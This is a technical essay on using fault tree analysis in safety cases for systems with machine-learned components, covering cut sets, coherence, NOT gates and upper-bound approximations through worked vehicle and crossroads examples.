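# Fault tree analysis in safety cases for machine-learned components

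## Fault trees, safety cases and learned components

Fault tree analysis is a way of finding out how a system can fail and how likely that failure is. An analyst starts from one unwanted outcome, such as a collision or an explosion, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga) traces the method to Bell Labs, where engineers developed it around 1960 for a ballistic missile. NASA adopted the method late. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of success that the agency turned away from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

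Engineers now want to use fault tree analysis on systems with learned components. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the software that detects pedestrians in a camera image. These components fail often by engineering standards, and they tend to fail together. They are also used in designs where a component that works correctly can contribute to an accident. An ordinary fault tree cannot express that without extra logic, which engineers usually then remove. Whether the simpler tree still gives a safe estimate of the risk depends on some fairly old mathematics and on whether its assumptions hold for learned components.

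### Gates and minimal cut sets

The unwanted outcome, at the top of the tree, is called the top event. The basic events, at the bottom, are the failures or conditions that the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the two levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input does. The output of a NOT gate occurs when its input does not. In algebra, X·Y stands for "X and Y", and X + Y for "X or Y".

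Take an invented vehicle. A learned detector looks for obstacles and commands the brakes. A learned monitor watches the same road and commands the brakes itself if the detector has missed something. Let A mean that the detector misses an obstacle, V that the monitor stays silent, and B that the brakes do not respond. The vehicle has two routes to a stop, and each route fails if its own component fails or the brakes do:

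failure to stop = (A + B)·(V + B)

Multiplying out gives A·V + A·B + B·V + B·B. The last term equals B. Since B alone causes the top event, A·B and B·V are redundant, and the expression reduces to B + A·V.

The minimal cut sets of this tree are {B} and {A, V}. Each is a set of failures that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were left out. The list is useful even without probabilities, because a set with one member is a single point of failure. Adding probabilities shows how much each set contributes to the total risk. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) works through a safety shutdown function with two detection paths and two valves. The function has seven minimal cut sets, and the one in which both valves fail accounts for about 95% of the total failure probability, so better sensors would hardly help.

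### From cut sets to a probability

The probability of a gate's output depends on how its inputs relate to each other:

| Gate | In general | Independent inputs | Inputs that always occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | P(X) · P(Y given X) | P(X) · P(Y) | P(X) |
| OR | P(X) + P(Y) − P(X·Y) | P(X) + P(Y) − P(X) · P(Y) | P(X) |

If events X and Y each have probability 0.1, the output of an AND gate has probability 0.01 when they are independent and 0.1 when they always occur together. For an OR gate, the corresponding probabilities are 0.19 and 0.1. A tendency to fail together therefore makes failure much more likely for a redundant pair, which is modelled by an AND gate, and slightly less likely for an OR gate. In a tree with both kinds of gate, it can raise or lower the probability of the top event.

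For the vehicle, suppose A and V each have probability 0.1, B has probability 0.001, and all three are independent. The cut sets then have probabilities 0.001 and 0.01, and the top event has probability 0.001 + 0.01 − 0.00001 = 0.01099. Multiplying up the original tree without first reducing it to cut sets gives 0.01018, which is too low because that calculation treats the vehicle as if it had two separate sets of brakes.

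With many cut sets the exact sum becomes unwieldy. The analyst must add the probabilities of all the sets, subtract those of all pairs occurring together, add back the triples, and so on. Seven cut sets already mean 127 terms. A binary decision diagram, a graph of the tree's logic, reaches the exact value by another road, but much software relies on one of two shortcuts. Write Qi for the probability of the i-th minimal cut set:

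- The rare-event approximation adds them up: P(top event) ≈ ΣQi.
- The minimal-cut upper bound is 1 − ∏(1 − Qi), where ∏ means the product over all the cut sets.

The minimal-cut upper bound is the probability the top event would have if the cut sets were independent. They usually are not, because the same basic event tends to appear in several of them. Esary and Proschan proved that the bound is never lower than the true probability for a coherent tree (defined below) with independent basic events. The rare-event sum is never lower than the minimal-cut upper bound, so any error in either approximation overestimates the probability, which safety engineers prefer to underestimating it.

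In a system that fails when any two of its three sensors fail, the rare-event sum overestimates the failure probability slightly more than the minimal-cut upper bound does. If each sensor fails with probability 0.1, the exact probability is 0.0280, the upper bound is 0.0297 and the sum is 0.0300. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the sum accurate when basic events have probabilities below 0.1, and advise a better method once the sum itself exceeds 0.1.

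### Coherence

The guarantee behind the minimal-cut upper bound holds only for coherent trees. To define the term, let xi equal 1 if component i has failed and 0 if it works, and let Φ(x) equal 1 if the top event occurs when the components are in state x. The tree is coherent if it meets two conditions:

- Every component matters. For each one there is some state of the others in which its failure changes Φ.
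- More failures never help. If every component that has failed in state y has also failed in state x, then Φ(x) ≥ Φ(y).

Jahanian also requires that the system fail when all its components have failed and work when they all work, but this follows from these two conditions. What follows relies almost entirely on the condition on additional failures. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that standard fault trees satisfy this condition automatically because they have no NOT gates.

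Now put traffic behind the invented vehicle. When the monitor raises the alarm, the vehicle stops hard, and a following vehicle that is too close (T) runs into it. Let P mean that the obstacle is actually in the vehicle's path, and leave brake failure aside. The accident is then

F = A·V·P + A·(not V)·T

Suppose the detector has missed an obstacle that is standing harmlessly beside the lane, with another vehicle close behind. If the monitor works, the vehicle brakes hard and the one behind hits it. If the monitor also fails, the vehicle drives past the obstacle safely. The additional failure prevents the accident, so the tree is not coherent.

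Ruijters and Stoelinga report that such a tree often indicates a modelling error, and Jahanian asks why a component's success should contribute to a system failure, and whether the design is at fault. The design may be at fault here, but the tree describes the vehicle correctly, and an analyst who has to assess the vehicle as built cannot leave the branch out. A NOT gate does not by itself make a tree non-coherent. For example, A + (not A)·B contains one but is logically equivalent to A + B, which is coherent.

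When a fault tree is not coherent, the minimal-cut formula can fail to give an upper bound. The two branches of F can never occur together, because the monitor cannot be both silent and not silent. The exact probability is therefore Q1 + Q2, while the formula gives Q1 + Q2 − Q1·Q2, which is less. Jahanian's example of a leaking gas pipe has the same structure, with four events at 0.05 each. The exact value is 0.0025000 and the formula gives 0.0024997. The difference is negligible, but the formula underestimates the probability. Instead of minimal cut sets, a non-coherent tree has prime implicants, which may include successes as well as failures.

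### Where a fault tree sits in a safety case

A probability alone seldom settles whether a system may go into service. It becomes part of a safety case, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as a body of evidence and a clear, defensible argument supporting a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. The claim might be that a shuttle bus is acceptably safe on one campus route in daylight. Test results and design records would be evidence, and the argument would explain why they justify the claim. British regulation requires safety cases for nuclear energy.

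*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a safety case template that includes a fault tree. The template begins with the claim that a system with learned components is acceptably safe. Because "acceptably safe" is vague, the template replaces this with the claim that the system meets a stated list of safety requirements, and separates out the quantitative ones. A fault tree then divides each system-level target among the components, so that an underwater vehicle's propeller and its image classifier each get a permitted probability of failure. The same tree can also be used to calculate the probability of the top event from measured component failure probabilities.

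This step depends on the fault tree analysis being sufficient, which Dong and colleagues call a side-claim. They illustrate how one might support this claim but leave its full development out of their paper. If the tree omits a combination of failures, or its calculations give too low a result, the figure for the whole system will be wrong even if the test evidence for every component is flawless.

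A safety case should also state when it expires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) compares an AI developer's safety case with practice in fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear energy. It calls for explicit expiry conditions based on model version, deployment context and capability thresholds. Deployment context matters more for a fault tree with learned components than for one that covers only valves.

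### How a learned component differs from a valve

A valve fails because something happens to it, such as the stem corroding or the actuator binding. Analysts usually give it a constant failure rate λ, assuming that early testing has removed the defective units and that the rest have not begun to wear out. The probability of failure within a time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small. The valves in Jahanian's shutdown function fail at a rate of 1.5 per million hours and are tested once a year, so each is unavailable about 0.66% of the time.

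Nothing in a trained network corrodes, and it has no wear-out rate. A network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, as Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out, so on any particular image it is either always right or always wrong. Chance comes in only through which images turn up. Its failure probability is therefore a sum over inputs x:

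P(failure) = Σ P(x), taken over the inputs x on which the network is wrong

Dong and colleagues use essentially the same quantity under the name "probability of misclassification per random input". They take P(x) from an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. The probability therefore depends on both the network and where it is used. Suppose a detector misses 2% of obstacles by day and 30% at night. The same detector would miss 4.8% overall on a route with 10% night driving and 16% on a route with 50%.

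The consequences of an error also depend on where it happens. Paterson and colleagues describe a vehicle that misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed, and another on a motorway that obeys a sign meant only for traffic leaving at the next exit and stops abruptly on the main carriageway.

Whether such errors belong in a fault tree is debatable. Recommended practice in aviation keeps software errors out of the numerical tree and relies on a rigorous development process to find them. Pai instead enters "insufficient performance" of a learned sign detector as a basic event, arguing that a long-run frequency of wrong answers is a legitimate probability. This seems right, because fault trees have long accepted a probability per demand for human errors, which also have no natural hourly rate, and a learned detector's errors resemble those more than they resemble valve failures. The harder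 problem is using that probability in the tree, because the usual calculation assumes that failures are rare and independent.

The assumption that failures are rare is doubtful for learned components. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that these components have significant error rates, partly because sensors capture the world incompletely and partly because learning is statistical, and that they tend to make more mistakes in uncommon situations. Pai's requirements for an aircraft braking system allow a miss on one image in ten. That rate is about fifteen times the unavailability of Jahanian's valve and is at the limit that NASA's handbook sets for simply adding probabilities.

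Pai can allow such a high miss rate because the system processes twelve images and needs only six detections. If misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is about 0.00005, well below the target of 0.0002 per taxi operation. If the detector always missed the sign in either all twelve images or none, the chance would be 0.1, five hundred times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent, and argues that the independence assumption can be used to set the requirement but not to verify that the detector meets it.

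Hardware also has this problem, called common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, three redundant parts that each fail once in a thousand times have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing together if they are independent. If just 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three parts, the chance rises to one in a hundred thousand. In hardware, the shared cause is typically a manufacturing flaw or a maintenance error, which an inspector can look for. Learned components can fail together even if all they share is the scene in front of them. Suppose the invented vehicle's monitor has the same error rates as the detector above, 2% by day and 30% at night, that 10% of driving is at night, and that the two err independently within each condition. Multiplying their overall error rates gives a joint failure rate of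 0.0023. The true rate is 0.0094, about four times as high, because both make more errors in the dark.

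## Drawing the tree for a system with learned components

An analyst draws a fault tree from the top down, and much of the work is wording the events. The standard instructions are in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Stamatelatos and colleagues call it the leading technical source on how to do the analysis. The handbook's examples are relays, valves and pumps, but most of its rules suit learned components too. The exception is its "no miracles" rule, which discourages negated events.

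### Wording the events

Every box in the tree should state what the fault is and when it occurs, as in "motor fails to start when it receives power" rather than "motor failure". If the statement does not fit, the *Fault Tree Handbook* advises drawing a bigger box.

"Accident" is too vague as the top event for the invented vehicle. A usable version is "on encountering an obstacle in or beside its lane, the vehicle hits the obstacle or is hit by a following vehicle". The analyst also has to write down the operating conditions, for instance one urban route, dry roads and speeds up to 40 km/h, by day and by night, because the detector's error rate applies only under them.

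"The network fails" is as vague as "motor failure", and a network that misses a pedestrian is still running normally as software. "The detector misses a pedestrian at night" is much better because it names a specific error, a condition and, by implication, a demand, meaning an occasion on which the detector ought to respond. The analyst must still decide what counts as one demand. A detector that processes ten images a second may miss a pedestrian in one image and find them in the next, in time for the vehicle to brake, so it makes more sense to count each pedestrian as one demand. The basic event is then that the detector does not report the pedestrian early enough for a normal stop. An error rate per image is a different quantity and should not be used as the probability of this event.

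An overall error rate from a test set does not measure how often a learned component's output is hazardous. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) distinguish accuracy from safety, since an inaccurate output can be harmless and an accurate one hazardous. In one of their examples, a lane-keeping function correctly locates and measures the distance to outdated lane markings, and the vehicle drifts into the neighbouring lane. In another, a drone has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which is often a good move, but it then meets an aircraft head-on, where the rules of the air require both to bank right. A fault tree that includes only misclassifications as learned failures would omit both accidents. Dong and colleagues use traffic lights to show that some misclassifications are not hazardous. Labelling a red light green affects safety,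 while labelling a green light red only hurts performance.

The *Fault Tree Handbook* sorts component faults into primary, secondary and command faults. A primary fault occurs in conditions for which the component is qualified, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian on the route where engineers tested it. A secondary fault occurs outside those conditions, for example in snow if the tests included none. In a command fault, the component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. The handbook gives the example of a drawbridge that opens when its attendant gives the command at a bad moment. The opening is a fault even though the bridge has not failed. A correct alarm from the vehicle's monitor is similar if it is raised when a lorry is close behind.

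### How published trees treat learned components

In *PANORover* (2021), Siemens engineers Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck try out their approach on a toy, a remote-controlled rover that overrides its driver and brakes or slows down when it detects an obstacle. Infrared sensors measure the distance to nearby objects, and a neural network detects traffic signs and more distant objects in the camera image. The engineers give each component its own fault tree, which shows the failures that reach the component from others, the failures that start inside it and the failures it passes on. They then join these component fault trees in the same way as the components are joined, which produces a fault tree for the whole rover.

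In an ordinary component fault tree, the basic events are failures with failure rates. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* adds "deficiencies" to make a component fault and deficiency tree. A deficiency combines a weakness in a function with the condition that triggers it. For example, the weakness might be a network's poor performance on dim images, and the trigger might be darkness. The paper analyzes two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, and uses the cut sets to find combinations of events that have no safeguard yet.

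The analysis does not include probabilities, because Zeller knows of no method yet for quantifying deficiencies. The rover's tree therefore does not need to assume that events are independent, but a list of cut sets alone can still make them look independent. If darkness triggers a deficiency in both a detector and its monitor, the cut set has two members and looks like a double failure, although darkness alone is enough to cause both. Zeller notes that it is sometimes better to model the weakness and the trigger as separate elements. That would help here, since the same "darkness" event could then appear in both branches.

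Dong and colleagues draw a fault tree, intended to be quantitative, for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. They begin with a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through the data flows in a system and asks what would happen if each one were, say, late or wrong. For example, if the object detector misclassifies something and passes a wrong value to the obstacle-avoidance software, the vehicle may come too close to a pipeline. The team writes this out as a chain of events, which becomes one path in a tree whose top event is the loss of a safe distance. The basic events include different types of misclassification and hardware failures, such as propeller failure.

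For the misclassifications, the figure is an estimated probability of error per random input. Dong and colleagues collect images in a simulated water tank and estimate how often each kind of image would occur in use. They then sample some of the images, measure how often the network errs on slight variations of each, and average the results, giving more weight to the more common images. The method assumes that successive inputs are independent, which is implausible when a vehicle films the same pipe for several seconds. It also assumes that the estimates for different regions of the input space are independent, which they concede is hard to justify in practice. They leave the rest of the calculation to conventional fault tree arithmetic, which normally treats basic events as independent too. Their published tree is partial and gives no top-event probability, so it only demonstrates the procedure.

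Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024) proposes a way to calculate the probability of every hazard on a project's register. Its basic events are violations of performance metrics, and engineers gather data on them in simulation and on the road. The company considers a single failure probability adequate for hardware but not for software or learned components, so it gives each basic event a histogram built from the times between violations. A computer draws failure probabilities from the histograms, combines them up the tree with the AND and OR formulas for independent inputs, and repeats this until it has a histogram for the top event.

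Histograms do not by themselves remove the assumption of independence. If the computer draws the error rates of a detector and a monitor separately, it will often pair a daytime rate for one with a night-time rate for the other. It will then underestimate how often both err, as multiplying their overall error rates does. Drawing both rates from the same hour of driving would account for the effect of darkness on both. Edge Case Research also warns that the method depends heavily on the quality of the trees, which may leave out triggering conditions nobody has thought of.

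### The tree for the invented vehicle

The invented vehicle needs four basic events. One demand is one obstacle in or beside the lane.

| Event | What happens, and when | Where a figure would come from |
|---|---|---|
| A | The detector does not report the obstacle early enough for a gentle stop | Tests on obstacles typical of the route |
| V | The monitor stays silent after the detector has missed the obstacle | Tests on the obstacles that the detector missed |
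| P | The obstacle is in the vehicle's path and not merely beside it | Positions of the missed obstacles |
| T | A following vehicle is too close for a hard stop | Records of the traffic behind |

A and V are errors of learned components, while P and T are conditions on the road. The wording of V follows the rule in the *Fault Tree Handbook* that if one input to an AND gate affects another, the description of the second should include the occurrence of the first. This rule matters a good deal for learned components. If the detector and the monitor each miss 2% of obstacles by day and 30% at night, and a tenth of driving is at night, the monitor misses 4.8% of all obstacles but 19.5% of those that the detector misses, because most of the detector's misses happen at night.

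The analyst works down from the top event, identifying only the immediate causes at each step. An accident is either a collision with the obstacle or a collision from behind. The hypothetical vehicle hits the obstacle if the obstacle is in its path and it does not brake. It fails to brake only if the detector misses the obstacle and the monitor does not raise the alarm. The vehicle is hit from behind if it stops hard while another vehicle is following too closely. When the detector works, the vehicle slows early and gently, so it stops hard only if the detector misses the obstacle and the monitor raises the alarm.

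- Accident (OR)
  - The vehicle hits the obstacle (AND)
    - P
    - The vehicle does not brake (AND)
      - A
      - V
  - A following vehicle hits the vehicle (AND)
    - T
    - The vehicle stops hard (AND)
      - A
      - not V

Multiplying out gives F = A·V·P + A·(not V)·T, as before. A late alarm has to count as silence, since the tree has no box for anything between a timely alarm and silence. The tree also leaves out alarms raised when there is no obstacle. Those can cause rear-end collisions too, but they arise on a different kind of demand and need a separate tree.

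Replacing the NOT gate with a fifth basic event, W, meaning "the monitor raises the alarm", hides the negation but does not remove it. Unless the analyst specifies how V and W are related, the software will allow for demands on which the monitor is both silent and not silent. An INHIBIT gate, which passes an event on only while a stated condition holds, does not remove the negation either. Sharvia and Papadopoulos (2008), in *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis*, call it a common misconception that this gate can replace NOT, because the logic is unchanged if the condition is that a component works.

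The expression for F omits one of the tree's prime implicants. If the detector misses an obstacle in the vehicle's path and another vehicle is close behind, there will be an accident whatever the monitor does. A·P·T is therefore a prime implicant as well, and it follows from the consensus law:

X·Y + (not X)·Z = X·Y + (not X)·Z + Y·Z

Jahanian finds the same kind of combination in the tree for a leaking gas pipe. An isolation valve should close when gas escapes. If it stays open, the gas may reach an ignition source. If it closes, pressure builds up behind it, and the pipe ruptures if a relief valve also fails. Jahanian regards the third combination, in which the relief valve fails and the ignition source is active, as a mathematical implication and not a practical scenario, because the position of the isolation valve already determines which accident is possible. For the vehicle, though,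 A·P·T is useful because it describes the demands on which a better monitor cannot help, but a better detector or a longer gap behind the vehicle would.

### Other ways negation enters a tree

In the vehicle and gas pipe examples, a safeguard creates a new hazard when it works correctly. Negation also enters fault trees in more ordinary ways, sometimes without a visible NOT gate.

The output of an exclusive-or gate occurs when exactly one of its two inputs does, so it stands for X·(not Y) + (not X)·Y. For example, a car might have two learned readers of speed-limit signs and hand control back to its driver whenever they disagree. If the top event is a sudden handover, it occurs when one reader misreads a sign, but not when both misread it in the same way. The *Fault Tree Handbook* considers the difference between exclusive-or and ordinary OR generally too small to matter. This is reasonable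 for hardware. If two independent failures each have a probability of 0.001, the output probability is 0.001998 for exclusive-or and 0.001999 for ordinary OR. At 0.3 each, however, the output probabilities are 0.42 and 0.51.

Some errors exclude each other. On a given demand, a detector can miss an obstacle or report one that is not there, but it cannot do both. If the tree contains both errors as basic events, software may combine them into a cut set that can never occur. The analyst can prevent this by joining the miss with the negated event "no false alarm" or by drawing separate trees for demands with and without an obstacle.

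Event trees are another source of NOT logic. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as an obstacle in the lane, and branches according to whether each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree for each safeguard gives the causes of its failure. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, in *Prime Implicants for Modularised Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Binary Decision Diagrams*, point out that NOT logic arises when the same component failure appears in more than one of these fault trees. Suppose the detector and the monitor share a camera. A camera failure would disable both, so on the branch where the detector fails and the monitor works, the camera must be working. According to *On the Exact Analysis of Non-Coherent Fault Trees* (2006), event trees are the main exception to practitioners' general reluctance to use non-coherent trees. That reluctance came from a lack of powerful methods for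 analysing them.

Missions with several phases need negation for a similar reason. As Sharvia and Papadopoulos note, a system can fail in a later phase only if it has survived the earlier ones. For example, an underwater vehicle that sinks during its survey cannot later crash while docking. A negated event can also refer to something other than a component's success. Jahanian describes a gas turbine that runs for a few hours a day. Losing its over-speed monitor can be catastrophic while the turbine is running but is a minor nuisance while it is idle, so an analyst may use a NOT gate to filter out the idle hours.

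### The dispute over NOT gates

Under the "no miracles" rule in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, if a component's normal working lets a chain of faults continue, the analyst should assume that the component works normally and not count on a "miraculous and totally unexpected failure" to break the chain. If normal working would stop the chain, the tree must include the failure that prevents normal working, joined to the rest of the chain by an AND gate.

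For the vehicle, the rule produces a tree without a NOT gate. When the monitor works normally, it prevents a collision with the obstacle, so V goes into that branch. Its normal operation also causes the collision from behind, so the analyst assumes normal operation in that branch and adds no event for the monitor. The result is A·V·P + A·T.

Besides the suspicion that the design is at fault, Sharvia and Papadopoulos report the objection that NOT gates complicate the analysis and add little information, because the probability that a component works is always close to one.

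That argument was reasonable for the hardware of the time. The *Fault Tree Handbook* puts the failure rates of active components such as relays and pumps generally above one in 10,000 demands, and those of passive components such as pipes two or three orders of magnitude lower. A failure that rare would look like a miracle if it happened just when it would help. But Johnston and Matthews (1983), whose work Sharvia and Papadopoulos review, showed that the probability of working is not always close to one. A power supply in a storm is one example, and the vehicle's monitor is another. With the error rates above, the monitor stays silent for almost a fifth of the obstacles that the detector misses. If another vehicle is close behind and the obstacle is beside the lane, that silence prevents a rear-end collision. Silence this frequent is no miracle, yet A·T counts every case in which it prevents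 a collision as an accident.

Andrews (2000) raised a different objection, that a tree simplified in this way can contain false minimal cut sets. An example at a crossroads, which Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews work through, shows how. Two cars, one behind the other, approach a red light, while a third car has a green light on the crossing road. Let R1 mean that the leading car fails to stop, R2 that the car behind it fails to stop, and W that the third car fails to continue. A crash can happen in two ways. The leading car runs the light and hits the crossing car, or it stops correctly and the car behind runs into it:

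crash = R1·(not W) + (not R1)·R2

R2·(not W) is also a prime implicant by the consensus law, because if the second car fails to stop and the third drives on, there is a crash whatever the leading car does. Deleting the successes and removing redundant terms leaves {R1} and {R2}. This makes either driver's error appear to be enough for a crash, although each also depends on what somebody else does. A reader of the simplified tree would conclude that running the red light always ends in a collision, even when the crossing car has not moved.

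How much this matters depends on the probabilities. The simplified tree adds only one situation, R1·W, in which the leading car runs the light and the crossing car stays put. If all three events are independent and each has probability 0.01, the true probability of a crash is 0.0198 and the simplified tree gives 0.0199. If each driver at the red light fails to stop 30% of the time and the crossing car stays put half the time, the figures are 0.36 and 0.51.

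NOT gates can also help designers. Take an oil leak, for example. A coherent tree shows only that a damaged pipe causes a leak. A tree with negation also shows that the oil supply must be working, which suggests shutting off the supply when the pipe breaks. Johnston and Matthews, who give this example, use the term "island of success" for a state in which a deliberate second failure prevents the accident. Beeson (2002) applied similar reasoning to repairs. If the failure of two components is catastrophic only while a third works, and all three have failed, engineers should repair the third last. Sharvia and Papadopoulos report both examples.

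The vehicle also has an island of success, because it is better for the monitor not to brake when another vehicle is close behind and the obstacle is beside the lane. The term A·(not V)·T shows this. A designer working from A·V·P + A·T would learn only that a silent monitor is dangerous, and might tune it to brake at the slightest doubt. That would reduce the first term and leave the second unchanged, but actual rear-end collisions would increase.

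Keeping the negation can make the tree harder to analyse. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews note that non-coherent trees tend to have more failure combinations, with more events in each, and that listing them can become unmanageable in a large system. Andrews (2001), in *The use of not logic in fault tree analysis*, found that binary decision diagrams overcome some of these difficulties. Jahanian leaves the analyst to decide whether to keep the negation. The analyst may prefer a simpler tree because it is easier to check, or a more pessimistic one for a safety margin.

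Both reasons justify simplifying a finished tree, but not leaving out the negation while drawing it. If an analyst applies the "no miracles" rule from the start and writes only A·T, later readers cannot tell that the tree ever depended on the monitor. If the analyst first records A·(not V)·T, a reviewer can see which event the simplification removed and ask how often the monitor is actually silent.

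## Removing the negated events

An analyst can still remove negated events from the tree before calculating anything. To keep the number of prime implicants manageable, Takaragi, Sasaki and Shingai (1983), in *An Algorithm for Obtaining Simplified Prime Implicant Sets*, assumed that components fail far less often than they work and deleted some of the events. The resulting probability is, if anything, too high.

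Much risk software still relies on that assumption, which is doubtful for learned components. However, the assumption affects only how close the result is to the true value. Whether the result errs on the high side is a logical question that depends on how the analyst removes the negated events.

### Pushing the NOT gates down

A NOT gate may stand over a whole branch of the tree. The analyst first rewrites gates with hidden negation, such as exclusive-or, in terms of AND, OR and NOT, and then applies De Morgan's laws:

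not (X·Y) = not X + not Y

not (X + Y) = (not X)·(not Y)

Each application of De Morgan's laws moves a NOT gate down one level and turns the AND gate beneath it into an OR gate, or an OR gate into an AND gate. Two NOT gates in a row cancel out. The analyst continues until only basic events are negated.

Jung (2024), in *Zero-suppressed ternary decision diagram algorithm for solving noncoherent fault trees*, gives a small example from nuclear risk assessment. An accident sequence is a path through an event tree on which some safety systems fail and others work. G1 stands for the failures on the path, and G2 for the failure of any system that is supposed to work, so the sequence is G1·(not G2). In the example,

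G1 = b·(a + c + e) = a·b + b·c + b·e

G2 = b·(c + d) = b·c + b·d

Applying De Morgan's laws twice gives

not G2 = not b + (not c)·(not d)

Multiplying this by G1 produces six products. Three of them contain both b and not b, and a fourth contains both c and not c. These four can never occur, so the analyst deletes them, which leaves

G1·(not G2) = a·b·(not c)·(not d) + b·e·(not c)·(not d)

The steps so far are exact. But Jung notes that the step from G2 to not G2 often fails in large trees. This is one reason analysts use shortcuts.

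### Three ways to drop the negation

The crudest shortcut is to treat every negated gate as certain. The analyst replaces "not G2" with "true", and only G1 remains.

The delete-term approximation takes more care. The analyst finds the minimal cut sets of G1 and G2 separately, which requires no negation if both are coherent. The analyst then deletes any cut set of G1 that contains a cut set of G2, because it would make one of the systems assumed to be working fail. Here b·c is on both lists, so the analyst deletes it from the list for G1.

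The third method starts from the fully expanded expression. The analyst deletes the contradictory products, strikes out the negated events in the others and removes any terms that have become redundant.

| Procedure | What happens in Jung's example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treat negated gates as certain | "not G2" disappears | a·b + b·c + b·e |
| Delete-term approximation | b·c goes, because it makes G2 occur | a·b + b·e |
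| Delete negated events from the expanded expression | (not c)·(not d) disappears from both products | a·b + b·e |

The extra term b·c describes a combination that cannot lead to this accident. That is a nuisance in a long list, and it can be seriously misleading when the false cut set has only one member. Sharvia and Papadopoulos analyse a standby system with two sources that share an input. If one source falls silent, the system puts out a wrong value. If both do, it puts out nothing. Let S1 and S2 be the failures of the sources and N the loss of the shared input. Leaving aside sources that send wrong values themselves, the system's output is wrong when exactly one source is silent:

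wrong value = (S1 + N)·not (S2 + N) + (S2 + N)·not (S1 + N)

Treating the negated gates as certain gives S1 + S2 + N, which wrongly makes the loss of the input (N) a single point of failure. Losing the input silences both sources at once, so it can never produce a wrong value. Sharvia and Papadopoulos get the same false cause when they leave out negation from the start. The other two procedures give S1 + S2.

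The agreement between these two procedures is no accident. The delete-term approximation always produces the monotone hull if G1 and G2 are coherent and both lists of cut sets are complete. To see why, take any minimal cut set C of G1:

- If C contains a cut set of G2, then G2 occurs whenever everything in C has failed, since further failures cannot prevent it. No accident of this kind ever includes all of C, so deleting C loses nothing.
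- If C contains no cut set of G2, suppose that exactly the components in C have failed and all others work. Then G1 occurs and G2 does not, so the accident happens. A coherent function that covers this state must also cover every state with additional failures, so C has to stay.

If G2 is not coherent, the method can badly underestimate the accident's probability. Suppose that G1 = c and G2 = c·(not d). The accident G1·(not G2) is then c·d. If a program first reduces G2 to its only minimal cut set, {c}, it will delete c from the list for G1 and report a probability of zero for an accident that happens whenever c and d both occur. Simplifying G2 makes it true in more states, so "not G2" becomes true in fewer, and an overestimate beneath the NOT gate becomes an underestimate above it. Pushing the NOT gates all the way down before reducing G2 avoids this.

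### Why the hull is an upper bound

Write the original tree F as a sum of products and delete the contradictory ones. Let H be the expression that remains after striking out the negated events. Now take any state of the components in which F is true:

1. At least one product in F is true in that state.
2. Every event in that product therefore has the required value, so all the failures in it have occurred.
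3. Striking out the negated events leaves only those failures, so the shortened product is true as well.
4. H contains the shortened product, or a still shorter one that makes it redundant, so H is true.

Every state that satisfies F therefore satisfies H, and

P(F) ≤ P(H)

This holds for failures of any probability, even dependent ones. Treating negated gates as certain also gives an upper bound if they do not lie beneath another NOT gate, because replacing an input to an AND or OR gate with "true" can only add states.

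H is also the smallest coherent function that covers F. In the state where only the failures in a shortened product have occurred, the original product is true, because everything it requires to work is working. A coherent function that covers F must then be true in that state and in all worse ones, so it must include the whole shortened product. The analyst will therefore get the same hull from any correct sum of products for F.

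Because H is coherent, the minimal-cut upper bound, which can fail for F itself, becomes valid again. If the basic events are independent and Qi is the probability of the i-th minimal cut set of H,

P(F) ≤ P(H) ≤ 1 − ∏(1 − Qi) ≤ ΣQi

*A Modern Fairy Tale*, a satirical essay about nuclear risk calculations, counts the states for F = a·b + (not a)·c. F is true in four of the eight possible combinations of a, b and c. The hull, a·b + c, is true in the same four and in one more, where a and c have occurred and b has not. If each event has a probability of 0.1, this extra state has a probability of 0.009, so the probability rises from 0.1 for F to 0.109 for the hull.

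### Minimal cut sets and prime implicants

In a coherent tree, the minimal cut sets are the prime implicants. *Mathematical foundations of minimal cutsets* (Rauzy, 2001) explains how the two differ in non-coherent trees. The work grew out of a very large non-coherent tree for a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system.

Rauzy's *Binary Decision Diagrams for Reliability Studies* defines the minimal cut sets of any tree as the prime implicants of its hull. Epstein and Rauzy's *Can We Trust PSA?* in effect gives a test for them. A set of failures is a cut set if the top event occurs when those failures and no others have happened. It is minimal if no smaller part of it passes the test.

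With this definition, the failures in a cut set of a non-coherent tree are only certain to cause the top event if nothing else fails, whereas in a coherent tree they cause it whatever else happens. This explains the "false" cut sets in the crossroads example. The leading car's failure to stop is a minimal cut set because it causes a crash when the other two drivers behave normally.

Rauzy leaves out the negated events on the grounds that failures are rare and undesirable, so only they carry useful information. This reasoning has exceptions, such as when an event represents the value of a physical quantity, so the definition lets the analyst choose which negated events to keep. This could be useful for a system that combines learned components with ordinary hardware. The analyst could keep "the monitor raises the alarm", which is far from certain, and delete "the relay works". The result would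 still cover every accident state, but the minimal-cut upper bound would no longer be guaranteed.

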